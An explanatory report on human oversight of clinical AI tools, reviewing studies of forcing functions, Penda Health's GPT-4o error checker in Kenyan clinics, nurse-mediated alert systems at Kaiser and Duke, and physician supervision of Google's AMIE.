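Participants rated the forcing functions as more complex than an immediate suggestion (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also rated them slightly lower for trust and preference, but those differences could be due to chance, and no single forcing function was significantly less popular than the others. Buçinca and colleagues still report a trade-off: when the advice was wrong, people performed best with the systems they liked and trusted least. The extra effort may not explain the lower ratings, since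 people who notice an AI's mistakes have good reason to trust it less.

Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that forcing functions mainly helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning people who enjoy mental effort, but the evidence for this is weak. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of people who found the main source of carbohydrate by 21 percentage points among those with a high need for cognition and 17 among those with a low need. The difference was clearer for the whole decision, where only the first group improved significantly, but both groups gained little (nine points and three).

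Ibrahim and colleagues cite this experiment to support the claim that people with a low need for cognition are more likely to overrely on AI, but its figures suggest the opposite. When the suggestion appeared immediately, people with a high need for cognition followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for people with a low need for cognition. Those with a low need for cognition more often made a different mistake of their own.

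### Forcing functions with clinicians

Later tests in medicine have been disappointing. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI was 96% accurate, but made its accuracy fall from about 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the next ten and zero on the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer first, and the other half answered before seeing it and could then revise.

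Average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The initial answers of people who answered before seeing the advice stayed about as accurate, so the later recordings were not clearly harder. These people lost accuracy by switching to the AI's answers. In the last block, their final answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for people who saw the AI's advice first. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, but there was no sign that answering first helped.

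Only six participants reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the claim of 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Those who answered first lost confidence in their initial answers before they lost trust in the AI. A forcing function can therefore make people form an opinion without making them stand by it. But the experiment is an extreme case, because few real systems fall from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 patients. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the sound and its picture on the screen, which may have confused people.

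In a larger experiment, *AI Watchdog* (2026) also found that three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations when 373 participants assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Teaching clinicians strategies for forcing themselves to think may not work either. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes a controlled trial in which medical students trained in such strategies made as many diagnostic errors as untrained students.

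These results do not rule out that forcing functions can work on clinicians, because their success may depend on how easily people can check the AI. *AI Watchdog* also describes five studies (731 participants in total) in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Someone unsure about a faint heart murmur can replay the recording but has nothing else to check the AI's answer against.

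A warning about a particular answer may help physicians more than a compulsory pause. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. As in Qazi's earlier trial, the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, along with a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each piece of advice. The accuracy rating averaged ratings from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

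The traffic light gave physicians new information about where to look, which a 30-second delay cannot do, and it did not force them to wait or commit. But the published average combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it does not show whether physicians became better at telling them apart. The light's reliability is also limited by that of the three models behind it, and physicians may check less carefully when all three miss the same error.

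### Who pays for the friction

The table compares a hard stop with a forcing function that delays the AI's advice, such as answering first or waiting.

| | Hard stop | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | The clinician loses a little time and the patient avoids a bad order | The clinician loses time and sometimes rejects good advice, which can harm the patient |
| The advice is wrong | The clinician has to seek an exemption, and the patient may go without treatment | The clinician's effort may protect the patient |
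| The case is urgent | Treatment waits for the exemption | Treatment can go ahead without the AI |

The last row shows the most important difference. A forcing function of this kind withholds the advice, so a doctor in a hurry can act without it, whereas a hard stop blocks the treatment. Designers can include an immediate exemption for emergencies, but any easy exemption also lets people bypass the hard stop when the advice is right.

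A forcing function adds only a short delay to each decision, so the total is easy to overlook. A 30-second wait on each of 60 decisions takes half an hour of a doctor's day. Most of that time is wasted if the AI is usually right, and other patients may have to wait longer. A doctor can also click through the step without thinking, or never ask for advice that appears only on request.

Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing functions only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision, much as an AI checker in Kenyan clinics interrupts only for likely errors. This would save time, but it requires predicting which cases those are. If the prediction relies on the AI's stated confidence, the interface won't prompt clinicians to think harder when the AI is confident but wrong.

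### Who has to give a reason

Requiring a written reason can make advice either harder to accept or harder to ignore. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) includes giving reasons for accepting or rejecting advice among the steps that have reduced overreliance. In hospitals, however, usually only people who reject the advice have to explain why. The Shanghai software let doctors who agreed with a warning revise the prescription without comment, and prompted them for a reason only if they disagreed. The Alabama allergy alerts worked the same way.

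Requiring clinicians to give a reason for overriding an alert makes it easier to agree, even if they have no strong view. The reason can also expose them to blame if the patient does badly, whereas nobody asks them to explain why they followed a bad recommendation. This pressure to agree is useful when the alert is nearly always right, but if the alert is often wrong, the hospital is increasing the alert's influence while appearing to ask for careful thought.

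The reasons clinicians select for overriding alerts are often poor evidence of what they were thinking. In Alabama, clinicians chose "Interaction noted, will take precautions" for 43% of overrides, more than any other reason, although the alerts were for allergies, not interactions. Physicians there told Masud and colleagues that they often expected the false alarms and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that common reasons such as "Will monitor" gave little information about why people override alerts.

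Free text can be more informative, if clinicians take the time to write it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 59.6% of them, and the reason they most often chose from the menu was that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement. They also wrote 98 comments, which mentioned patients who could not tolerate the recommended drug, disagreement with the advice, and leaving the decision to another doctor. A hospital could use such comments to correct the alert.

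Asking everyone for a reason would treat both choices equally, but add work to every case where the advice is good. A rule that requires less work would record the clinician's first answer and ask for a reason only if the AI disagrees, whether or not the clinician then switches. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no cases, clinicians would give 38 reasons instead of 100. None of these studies tested such a rule with clinicians.

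The reasons doctors give are also more useful if somebody reads them in time. In Shanghai, a pharmacist who was online had 30 seconds to respond to a doctor's reason before the prescription went through. Pharmacists reviewed only about 1% of the flagged prescriptions.

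## An AI checker in Kenyan clinics that interrupts only for likely errors

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years plus an internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Penda's record software includes AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check clinicians' entries for mistakes. It interrupts them only when it finds a likely error, to save time and limit alert fatigue. In two large studies with real patients, independent physicians judged that clinicians with the tool made better decisions, but neither study showed that patients did better.

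### Why Penda stopped waiting for clinicians to ask

The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Some clinicians said they saved it for complex or unclear cases. This saves time, but clinicians who are confident in a wrong decision won't ask for advice.

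In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the button to ask for advice. In 62% of these visits, the advice led to no change in the notes. The physicians found harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and in 67 of those (58%) the final notes reflected at least part of the harmful advice. Clinicians acted on helpful advice much less often. They reduced a risk in their original notes in 118 visits and left one in place in 362 despite helpful advice, so they acted on it about 25% of the time.

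Inertia, rather than a preference for bad advice, could explain much of why clinicians appeared to follow harmful advice more often than helpful advice. An audit of the most serious cases found that in most of them the tool had failed to correct a mistake, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who changed nothing would count as following the advice in those cases, but as ignoring it when the tool had given helpful advice.

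### One visit with the background checker

In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that checks every visit automatically. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, describes one such visit in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). A four-month-old boy had a fever and a stuffy nose, and she thought he had a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert advising her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whoosh, and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She says that without the alert she would have sent him home.

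Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain how the checker works:

1. The clinician fills in part of the record, such as the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines.
2. When the clinician moves on to another part, the software sends GPT-4o everything entered so far, with a summary of relevant guidelines and examples of good and bad entries.
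3. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.
5. After a red alert, the clinician can change the entry, which triggers another check, or leave it as it is.

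This workflow is human-first for each part of the record. Clinicians write their diagnosis, for example, before GPT-4o comments on it. But they get its advice about the notes before they write the diagnosis, so that advice can change which diseases they consider, as it did for Njeri.

GPT-4o also reads the clinician's diagnosis without first making its own. In the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-4o was especially prone to adopting clinicians' mistakes, so it might approve a diagnosis it would not have reached alone.

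Clinicians who write a plan first can still be willing to revise it. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan and then saw a language model's feedback. They changed what they prescribed for more than half of the patients.

### Tuning the alerts

Penda first considered running the checks when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda solved this by checking each part of the record as the clinician finished it. At first, acknowledging a red alert also triggered a check of whatever the clinician was still typing, which could produce another red alert about unfinished notes. Penda changed the software to prevent this.

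Penda set the threshold for each colour mainly by rewriting the instructions and examples given to GPT-4o. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate, trigger a red alert because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Early versions also raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Those alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to write far more than they usually did, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

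The first design had only red alerts. Penda added yellow ones for less serious problems. It also added the green tick, because clinicians were pausing in case an alert was coming.

Even after this tuning, the tool interrupted often. During the 2025 study, between 35% and 45% of visits had a red alert on the first check of at least one part of the record.

### Fewer errors, after a lot of coaching

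Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025, although the two groups in their paper add up to 39,579. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each clinic. For the other half, the software ran the same checks but hid the results.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that these relative reductions lowered diagnostic errors from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

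The physicians often disagreed about whether a treatment contained an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement was only 22% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. But random disagreement would not favour either group, so it cannot explain the improvement.

A bigger concern is that the physicians saw only the written record. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study, and some treatment errors involved missing advice to the patient. A clinician who had always given that advice but only now wrote it down would seem to have improved. But the tool also reduced prescriptions of the wrong medicine, which is harder to explain by better note-taking.

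OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and helped analyse and report the results. Several of the paper's authors worked for OpenAI, and most of the others worked for Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings offer some protection against bias, but both organisations had an interest in a good result.

At first, in February, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, which could be due to chance. About 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, although only one group could see the alerts. Penda then sped up the software, appointed enthusiastic clinicians to coach their colleagues, and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Penda made these changes at around the same time, so the study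 cannot show how much each contributed.

The ranking rewarded clinicians for following GPT-4o's advice, whether or not it was right. A clinician who correctly rejected a red alert would drop in the ranking just like one who ignored a good alert. The physicians' ratings suggest this could have happened often.

| Colour of the final check | Diagnoses with an error | Treatments with an error |
|---|---|---|
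| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

Errors were about twice as common after a red check as after a green one, but the physicians found no meaningful error in more than half of the diagnoses that ended in red. Clinicians could leave those diagnoses unchanged, but doing so hurt their standing.

### Did clinicians learn from the alerts?

Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which at least one first check was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study. For clinicians without it, the hidden checks would have produced a red alert in 45% to 50% of visits throughout. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out.

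The hidden checks rule out some other explanations. If Penda had made the thresholds more lenient, or if patients had become easier to treat, red alerts would have fallen in both groups. Better notes could also have led to better diagnoses later in the same visit, but red alerts about the history alone fell too.

Some of the learning may have come from the coaching instead of the alerts. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that GPT-4o would not flag, without changing how they treated patients.

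Even if clinicians did change their practice, fewer red alerts show only that they agreed with GPT-4o more often. If GPT-4o had been wrong about a drug, clinicians who adopted its mistake would also have received fewer alerts. Practice Fusion's opioid alert probably had a lasting effect on doctors' prescribing, so clinicians can learn bad habits from software.

A better test would be to take the tool away and see whether clinicians still made fewer errors. Penda may already have the data, because a second trial started four days after this study ended and assigned clinicians to groups again. Some clinicians who worked without the tool in that trial had probably used it the week before. If they had learned from it, independent physicians should find fewer errors in their work than in the work of colleagues who had never had it.

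### Better decisions without better outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published that trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical help to build the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

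Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the visits and gave better ratings to clinicians who had the tool. The odds of a higher rating were 74% greater for the diagnosis and 71% greater for the treatment plan.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or dying. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but this could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

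The raw and adjusted results differ in direction, probably because the two groups of patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at the first clinic were more likely to need further care whoever treated them, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it is compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase.

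Agweyu and colleagues planned a trial large enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Few medical tools halve the failure rate, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller but useful benefit. Under the trial's assumptions, reliably detecting a 23% reduction would take more than 40,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference.

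Better decisions may not produce visibly better outcomes, partly because bad outcomes are rare. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover within two weeks even if their treatment is imperfect, so a follow-up call usually wouldn't reveal any benefit from correcting an error. Other errors, such as missing a case of high blood pressure, might do harm only years later.

But the decisions themselves may also have improved less than the ratings suggest. The trial found no significant difference in how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly for patients with a fever, prescribed malaria drugs without a positive test, or diagnosed high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they do not rule out an improvement. Still, if the tool made clinicians much better at treating patients, and not only at writing notes, some of these measures should have started to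 improve. Some control clinicians had recently used the tool, which may also have narrowed the gap between the groups.

Patients' own reports can also be a poor guide. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better after about a week, compared with 4.3% of other patients, but this difference could be due to chance. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). A tool that stopped unnecessary antibiotics could therefore improve treatment while leaving more patients dissatisfied.

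### How often clinicians followed wrong alerts

Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that AI can fit into clinical work without undermining "clinician autonomy". The clinicians were free to reject the advice, but we need to know which advice they rejected to judge whether they used that freedom well.

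The 2025 study did not measure this because it counted unresolved red alerts without checking whether each alert was right. The trial provides better evidence because the six family physicians judged 1,000 red alerts and what clinicians did about them.

| Physicians' view of the alert | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate (918 alerts) | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
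| Neutral (40) | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Unsafe or inappropriate (42) | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Clinicians at least partly followed 78% of the good alerts and 60% of the bad ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, although they fully followed about a fifth of each kind. Because there were only 42 bad alerts, the true value of the 60% figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%.

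This is the closest thing to a harmful switching rate from real patients in either study, but the trial did not report how often clinicians had been right at first. If a clinician's original plan was also unsafe, following an unsafe alert may have done no extra damage. The figures also cover only red alerts, not clinicians' responses to bad yellow ones.

Clinicians followed few bad alerts mainly because only 42 of the 1,000 alerts were bad. They at least partly followed 25 of those 42, and at the same rate they would have done so for about 180 if 300 had been bad. The tool's good safety record therefore depends heavily on GPT-4o usually being right, and much less on clinicians catching its mistakes.

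Because the advice was so good, underuse was a more common problem than overreliance. Clinicians ignored 206 good alerts, eight times the number of bad alerts they followed. The physicians considered only 18 of the 232 refusals justified, and they objected to 487 of the 573 cases in which clinicians partly followed an alert.

The physicians may have been too strict, since they were reading records afterwards and could not see everything the clinician saw. For example, a clinician might skip a recommended test because the patient could not afford it. Njeri told Michigan Public that the advice is seldom wrong but helps her only about half the time, so clinicians may have rejected some advice that was correct but not worth acting on.

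However, ignoring a good alert can have serious consequences. During the first weeks of the 2025 study, a baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. Red alerts did not always appear at that stage, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm, but they looked for such cases in just 12 safety reports, which depend on staff noticing that something has gone wrong.

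### What a green tick does to vigilance

Most research on alerts is about how people respond when one appears. A checker that looks at every entry also influences people when it finds nothing, because they may take a green tick as approval and stop looking for mistakes. Breast-screening readers in the study by Taib and colleagues missed more cancers when the AI had failed to mark them, and a green tick is more reassuring than an unmarked image. Njeri compares the tool to a superior who sometimes tells her "you're doing okay".

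But the physicians in the 2025 study found a meaningful error in 21% of the diagnoses and 34% of the treatments that ended with a green tick. Some of these errors may reflect disagreement among the physicians, but a clinician who takes the tick as proof that the plan is sound will still be wrong fairly often.

Neither study measured whether clinicians became less careful after a green tick. Clinicians with the tool made fewer errors overall in 2025, so the alerts prevented more errors than any loss of vigilance caused. In visits with only a few checks, clinicians with and without the tool also had similar rates of treatment errors, as rated by another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1. This is mildly reassuring, but those visits included checks of every colour, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of green ticks.

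Penda could investigate this with the data it already has. The hidden checks identify which entries by clinicians without the tool would have received a green tick. Physicians could compare what those clinicians did next with what other clinicians did after seeing a tick, using visits from early in the study, before the alerts had changed anyone's habits. More errors among those who saw the tick would suggest that it had made them less careful.

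Penda could also replace the tick with a less reassuring grey label reading "check complete". Penda added the tick so that clinicians would know the check had finished, and the label would serve that purpose without implying approval of the plan.

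## Putting another person between the AI and the decision-maker

Penda's alerts go straight to the clinician who is treating the patient. A hospital can instead send alerts to another person, who checks them and decides what to pass on. This arrangement, called mediation, can put a nurse between the software and a doctor, or a doctor between the software and a patient. In the largest study of it, fewer patients died at hospitals that had the system. But those hospitals made so many other changes at the same time that nobody knows how much the mediators contributed.

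### Nurses who check alerts for the wards

Kaiser Permanente, an American company that both insures patients and treats them, uses the Advance Alert Monitor at its 21 hospitals in Northern California. The system looks for ward patients whose condition is about to get much worse. Escobar (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, describes how it works:

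1. Every hour, a statistical model estimates each patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care in the next 12 hours. It uses vital signs, laboratory results and medical history.
2. If the risk reaches 8%, a specially trained nurse who works remotely gets an alert.
3. This nurse reads the patient's chart and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who has no regular patients to look after.
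4. The rapid-response nurse assesses the patient and contacts the patient's doctor.
5. The doctor decides what to do, which may mean moving the patient to intensive care or calling in palliative care specialists.
6. The remote nurse keeps monitoring the patient and checks that staff follow the program's procedures.

Kaiser hid the score from ward staff at 19 hospitals to limit alert fatigue, but clinicians at the two pilot hospitals could see it on their screens. Escobar does not report how many alerts the remote nurses decided not to pass on.

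Kaiser introduced the program at the 19 hospitals in stages between August 2016 and January 2019, which let the researchers compare hospitals that already had it with hospitals that were still waiting. They ran the model on past records to find patients who would have triggered an alert if the program had been running.

Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 15.8% of patients died at hospitals with the program and 20.4% at hospitals without it. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, trends over time and other differences, the risk of death was 16% lower with the program (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). That is about one fewer death for every 26 patients who reached the threshold. Escobar puts the total at 520 deaths avoided a year, although multiplying the paper's figures of 3.0 deaths per 1,000 hospital stays and 153,000 stays a year gives about 460.

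### Was it the model or the nurses?

Kaiser mostly chose the order in which hospitals started for practical reasons, so this was not a randomised trial. Raw mortality fell at all 19 hospitals, but that would also happen if care was improving everywhere. Mortality hardly changed among patients who never reached the threshold (relative risk 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02), so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation, unless it mainly helped the sickest patients.

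Even if the program did save lives, the study can't show which part was responsible, because each hospital got the model, the remote nurses, the rapid-response procedures and a new approach to palliative care as a package. The researchers also found no clinically significant differences in the treatments patients received or in how often staff measured vital signs, so it is unclear what staff did differently. Escobar does not rule out a broad change in the hospitals' culture. Kaiser Permanente (2020) itself credits new workflows and closer collaboration as well as the software.

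Earlier studies that Escobar cites don't settle the question. In one, an automated warning score changed neither deaths nor admissions to intensive care, and ward nurses largely ignored it, which suggests that a score alone does little. A randomised trial that sent alerts to a rapid-response team found shorter hospital stays but no fewer deaths, so adding a team doesn't necessarily reduce deaths either. To separate the effect of the alerts from that of the remote nurses, some hospitals would have to show the alerts directly to ward staff while others had remote nurses check charts without the model.

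### A phone call instead of a pop-up

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina also turned to nurses after clinicians cancelled 86% of the notifications from its earlier sepsis warning, which appeared more than 100 times a day for some patients. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, describe the replacement, Sepsis Watch, which they helped to build. A deep learning model estimates the sepsis risk of every patient in the emergency department. A rapid-response nurse watches the results on an iPad screen that the doctors do not see, and phones the senior emergency doctor about patients at high risk.

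The nurses could not diagnose sepsis or start treatment, and were supposed to call about every high-risk patient. At the threshold Duke chose, 20% of alerts were right, so if the nurses had just read out the results, four out of five calls about these patients would have been false alarms.

Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the doctors. The nurses read the patient's chart before calling a doctor about a risk score, and when the chart contained little information, they often waited for more. One nurse described a typical call, in which the nurse mentioned the patient's cough and the tests the doctor had already ordered, then asked, "Are you thinking sepsis?"

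In *Repairing Innovation*, an ethnographic study of the same system, Elish and Watkins call this work "repair". Sepsis Watch had disrupted the usual relations between nurses and doctors, because a nurse in another part of the hospital was now questioning a senior doctor's judgment. The nurses had to manage that hierarchy and think carefully about how to present each risk score. Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals often overlook and undervalue this work, although the software depends on it. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, the nurses also drew on what they knew about the emergency team's schedules.

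Hierarchy also led nurses to hold back. One told Sandhu and colleagues that instructing an emergency doctor to start antibiotics "wouldn't go down too well". Holding back would weaken the influence of good alerts as well as bad ones. Sepsis needs fast treatment, but calls could also come late because a busy doctor might be out of reach for an hour or two.

The doctors were less impressed with the system than the nurses were. One complained that every call disrupted work. Another said that ordering blood cultures seemed to guarantee a call an hour later. If so, the model was partly responding to the doctor's own suspicion of infection, much as GPT-4 repeated physicians' diagnoses when it was given them. A nurse who reads the chart can spot this and avoid presenting the alert as independent evidence.

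It is unclear whether Sepsis Watch improved care. The review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that compliance with treatment guidelines improved, but its only compliance figures are from before the launch.

### What a mediator can add

A mediator who filters alerts helps only by stopping a larger share of the wrong ones than of the right ones. Suppose 20 out of 100 alerts are right, as at Duke's threshold, and a nurse passes on 18 of those and 32 of the 80 wrong ones. The doctor gets 50 calls instead of 100, and 36% of them are right instead of 20%, but the doctor isn't called about two patients who needed attention. A nurse who passed on half of each kind would halve the interruptions without making the calls more reliable. Neither Kaiser nor Duke has reported what shares of right and wrong alerts its nurses pass on, though these would be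 the best measure of what the nurses contribute.

A mediator can become good at judging alerts through practice. About 34 patients a day reached the alert threshold across Kaiser's 19 hospitals, or fewer than two per hospital. A ward doctor would rarely see an alert, while a remote team could see dozens and learn what false alarms look like. Sendak and colleagues think that staff trusted Sepsis Watch too much at first and adjusted over time. But a nurse's quickest feedback is the doctor's opinion, so the nurse might learn to predict what doctors will agree with instead of who has sepsis.

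Mediation also removes the AI's own presentation. Duke's doctors heard a risk category and some facts from the chart, but didn't see the colours on the screen. Removing the presentation would matter more if the AI were a language model giving fluent explanations. But the mediator can be persuasive too, and may hide where the advice came from. In the breast-screening study that compared an AI with a human first reader, the second reader was better at overruling the AI's mistakes than a colleague's. A nurse who accepted the AI's mistake and presented it as a personal concern might therefore mislead a doctor more easily than the AI itself would. Duke's nurses could avoid this by saying that they were calling from Sepsis Watch.

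However, a mediator who sees only alerts can't catch the patients the AI misses. Kaiser's model flags 49% of deteriorating patients at its threshold, so the remote nurses get no warning about the other 51%.

### A doctor between the AI and the patient

Google has tested mediation with AMIE, its medical AI, which can interview patients by text. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), which asks about symptoms but may not give the patient a diagnosis or treatment plan. A second AI program checks each reply for such advice and rewrites it if necessary. After the interview, g-AMIE gives a supervising physician a summary, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. The physician can read the whole conversation, edit the documents, and either send the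 message or arrange a follow-up.

The researchers compared g-AMIE with 20 early-career primary care physicians and with a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who can treat patients but often work under a physician. All followed the same rules in text conversations with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. More experienced physicians supervised without knowing whether an AI or a person had conducted the interview, and other physicians then evaluated the results.

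| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview contained no individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis was right | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Supervisor approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Supervisor's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Evaluators rated the overall result favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

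The comparison probably makes the human clinicians look worse than they are. They had no training in this way of working, and physicians in particular are used to discussing a diagnosis while they interview a patient. All the researchers worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Supervising g-AMIE took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. It took slightly longer than supervising the human clinicians, probably because g-AMIE wrote longer notes. Physicians said in interviews that reviewing and editing took considerable effort.

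The supervisors saw a clinically significant reason to edit g-AMIE's message to the patient in 45% of scenarios, and its plan in 50%. But their edits improved the diagnosis in only four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Vedadi and colleagues point out that this may be regression towards the mean, since a good draft has more room to get worse than to get better. The supervisors did consistently correct details that g-AMIE had made up.

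The evaluators also judged that the supervisor had not edited g-AMIE's message appropriately in 43.3% of scenarios. Some of this may be ordinary disagreement between doctors, who did not have the same clinic or available tests in mind. Still, supervision gave little protection against errors of judgment. The supervisors read the AI's diagnosis before forming their own, and the experiment did not test whether they would have done better by forming their own first.

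### Supervision in 2026

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried AMIE with 100 real patients who had urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, in tentative terms, while a physician watched every conversation live. The physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, though with 100 conversations the true rate of such stops could be as high as about 3%. Physicians commented to patients three times, once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the supervision contributed to safety.

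Each patient's own doctor was meant to read the patient's conversation with AMIE before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys doctors completed, they said they had not had a chance to. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses could then influence the doctor through the patient, who might arrive with it in mind. AMIE's leading diagnosis was right for 56% of patients.

The randomised trial *A large language model for complex cardiology care* had more encouraging results. General cardiologists reported clinically significant made-up content in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, the model tested. They usually identified it, and their assessments with AMIE contained fewer errors overall. But if the cardiologists were the only ones checking for made-up content, the 6.5% excludes any they missed.

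### Does the reviewer really review?

The most obvious objection to mediation is that the mediator may defer to the AI too. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes an elderly woman on dialysis who arrived at a Nevada emergency department with very low blood pressure. The hospital's software flagged possible sepsis, and the nurse in charge acted on the alert. The usual treatment includes intravenous fluids, which can be dangerous for dialysis patients. The nurse in charge failed to catch this problem, but another nurse caught it in an unplanned check.

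If reviewers change little of an AI's draft, a hospital can't tell from that alone whether they are deferring to the AI. *KnowBench* (2026), from the medical software company Knowtex, reports that clinicians kept at least 95.7% of the AI's draft text in more than a million patient notes. They might have kept that much because the drafts were excellent or because they signed the notes without reading them.

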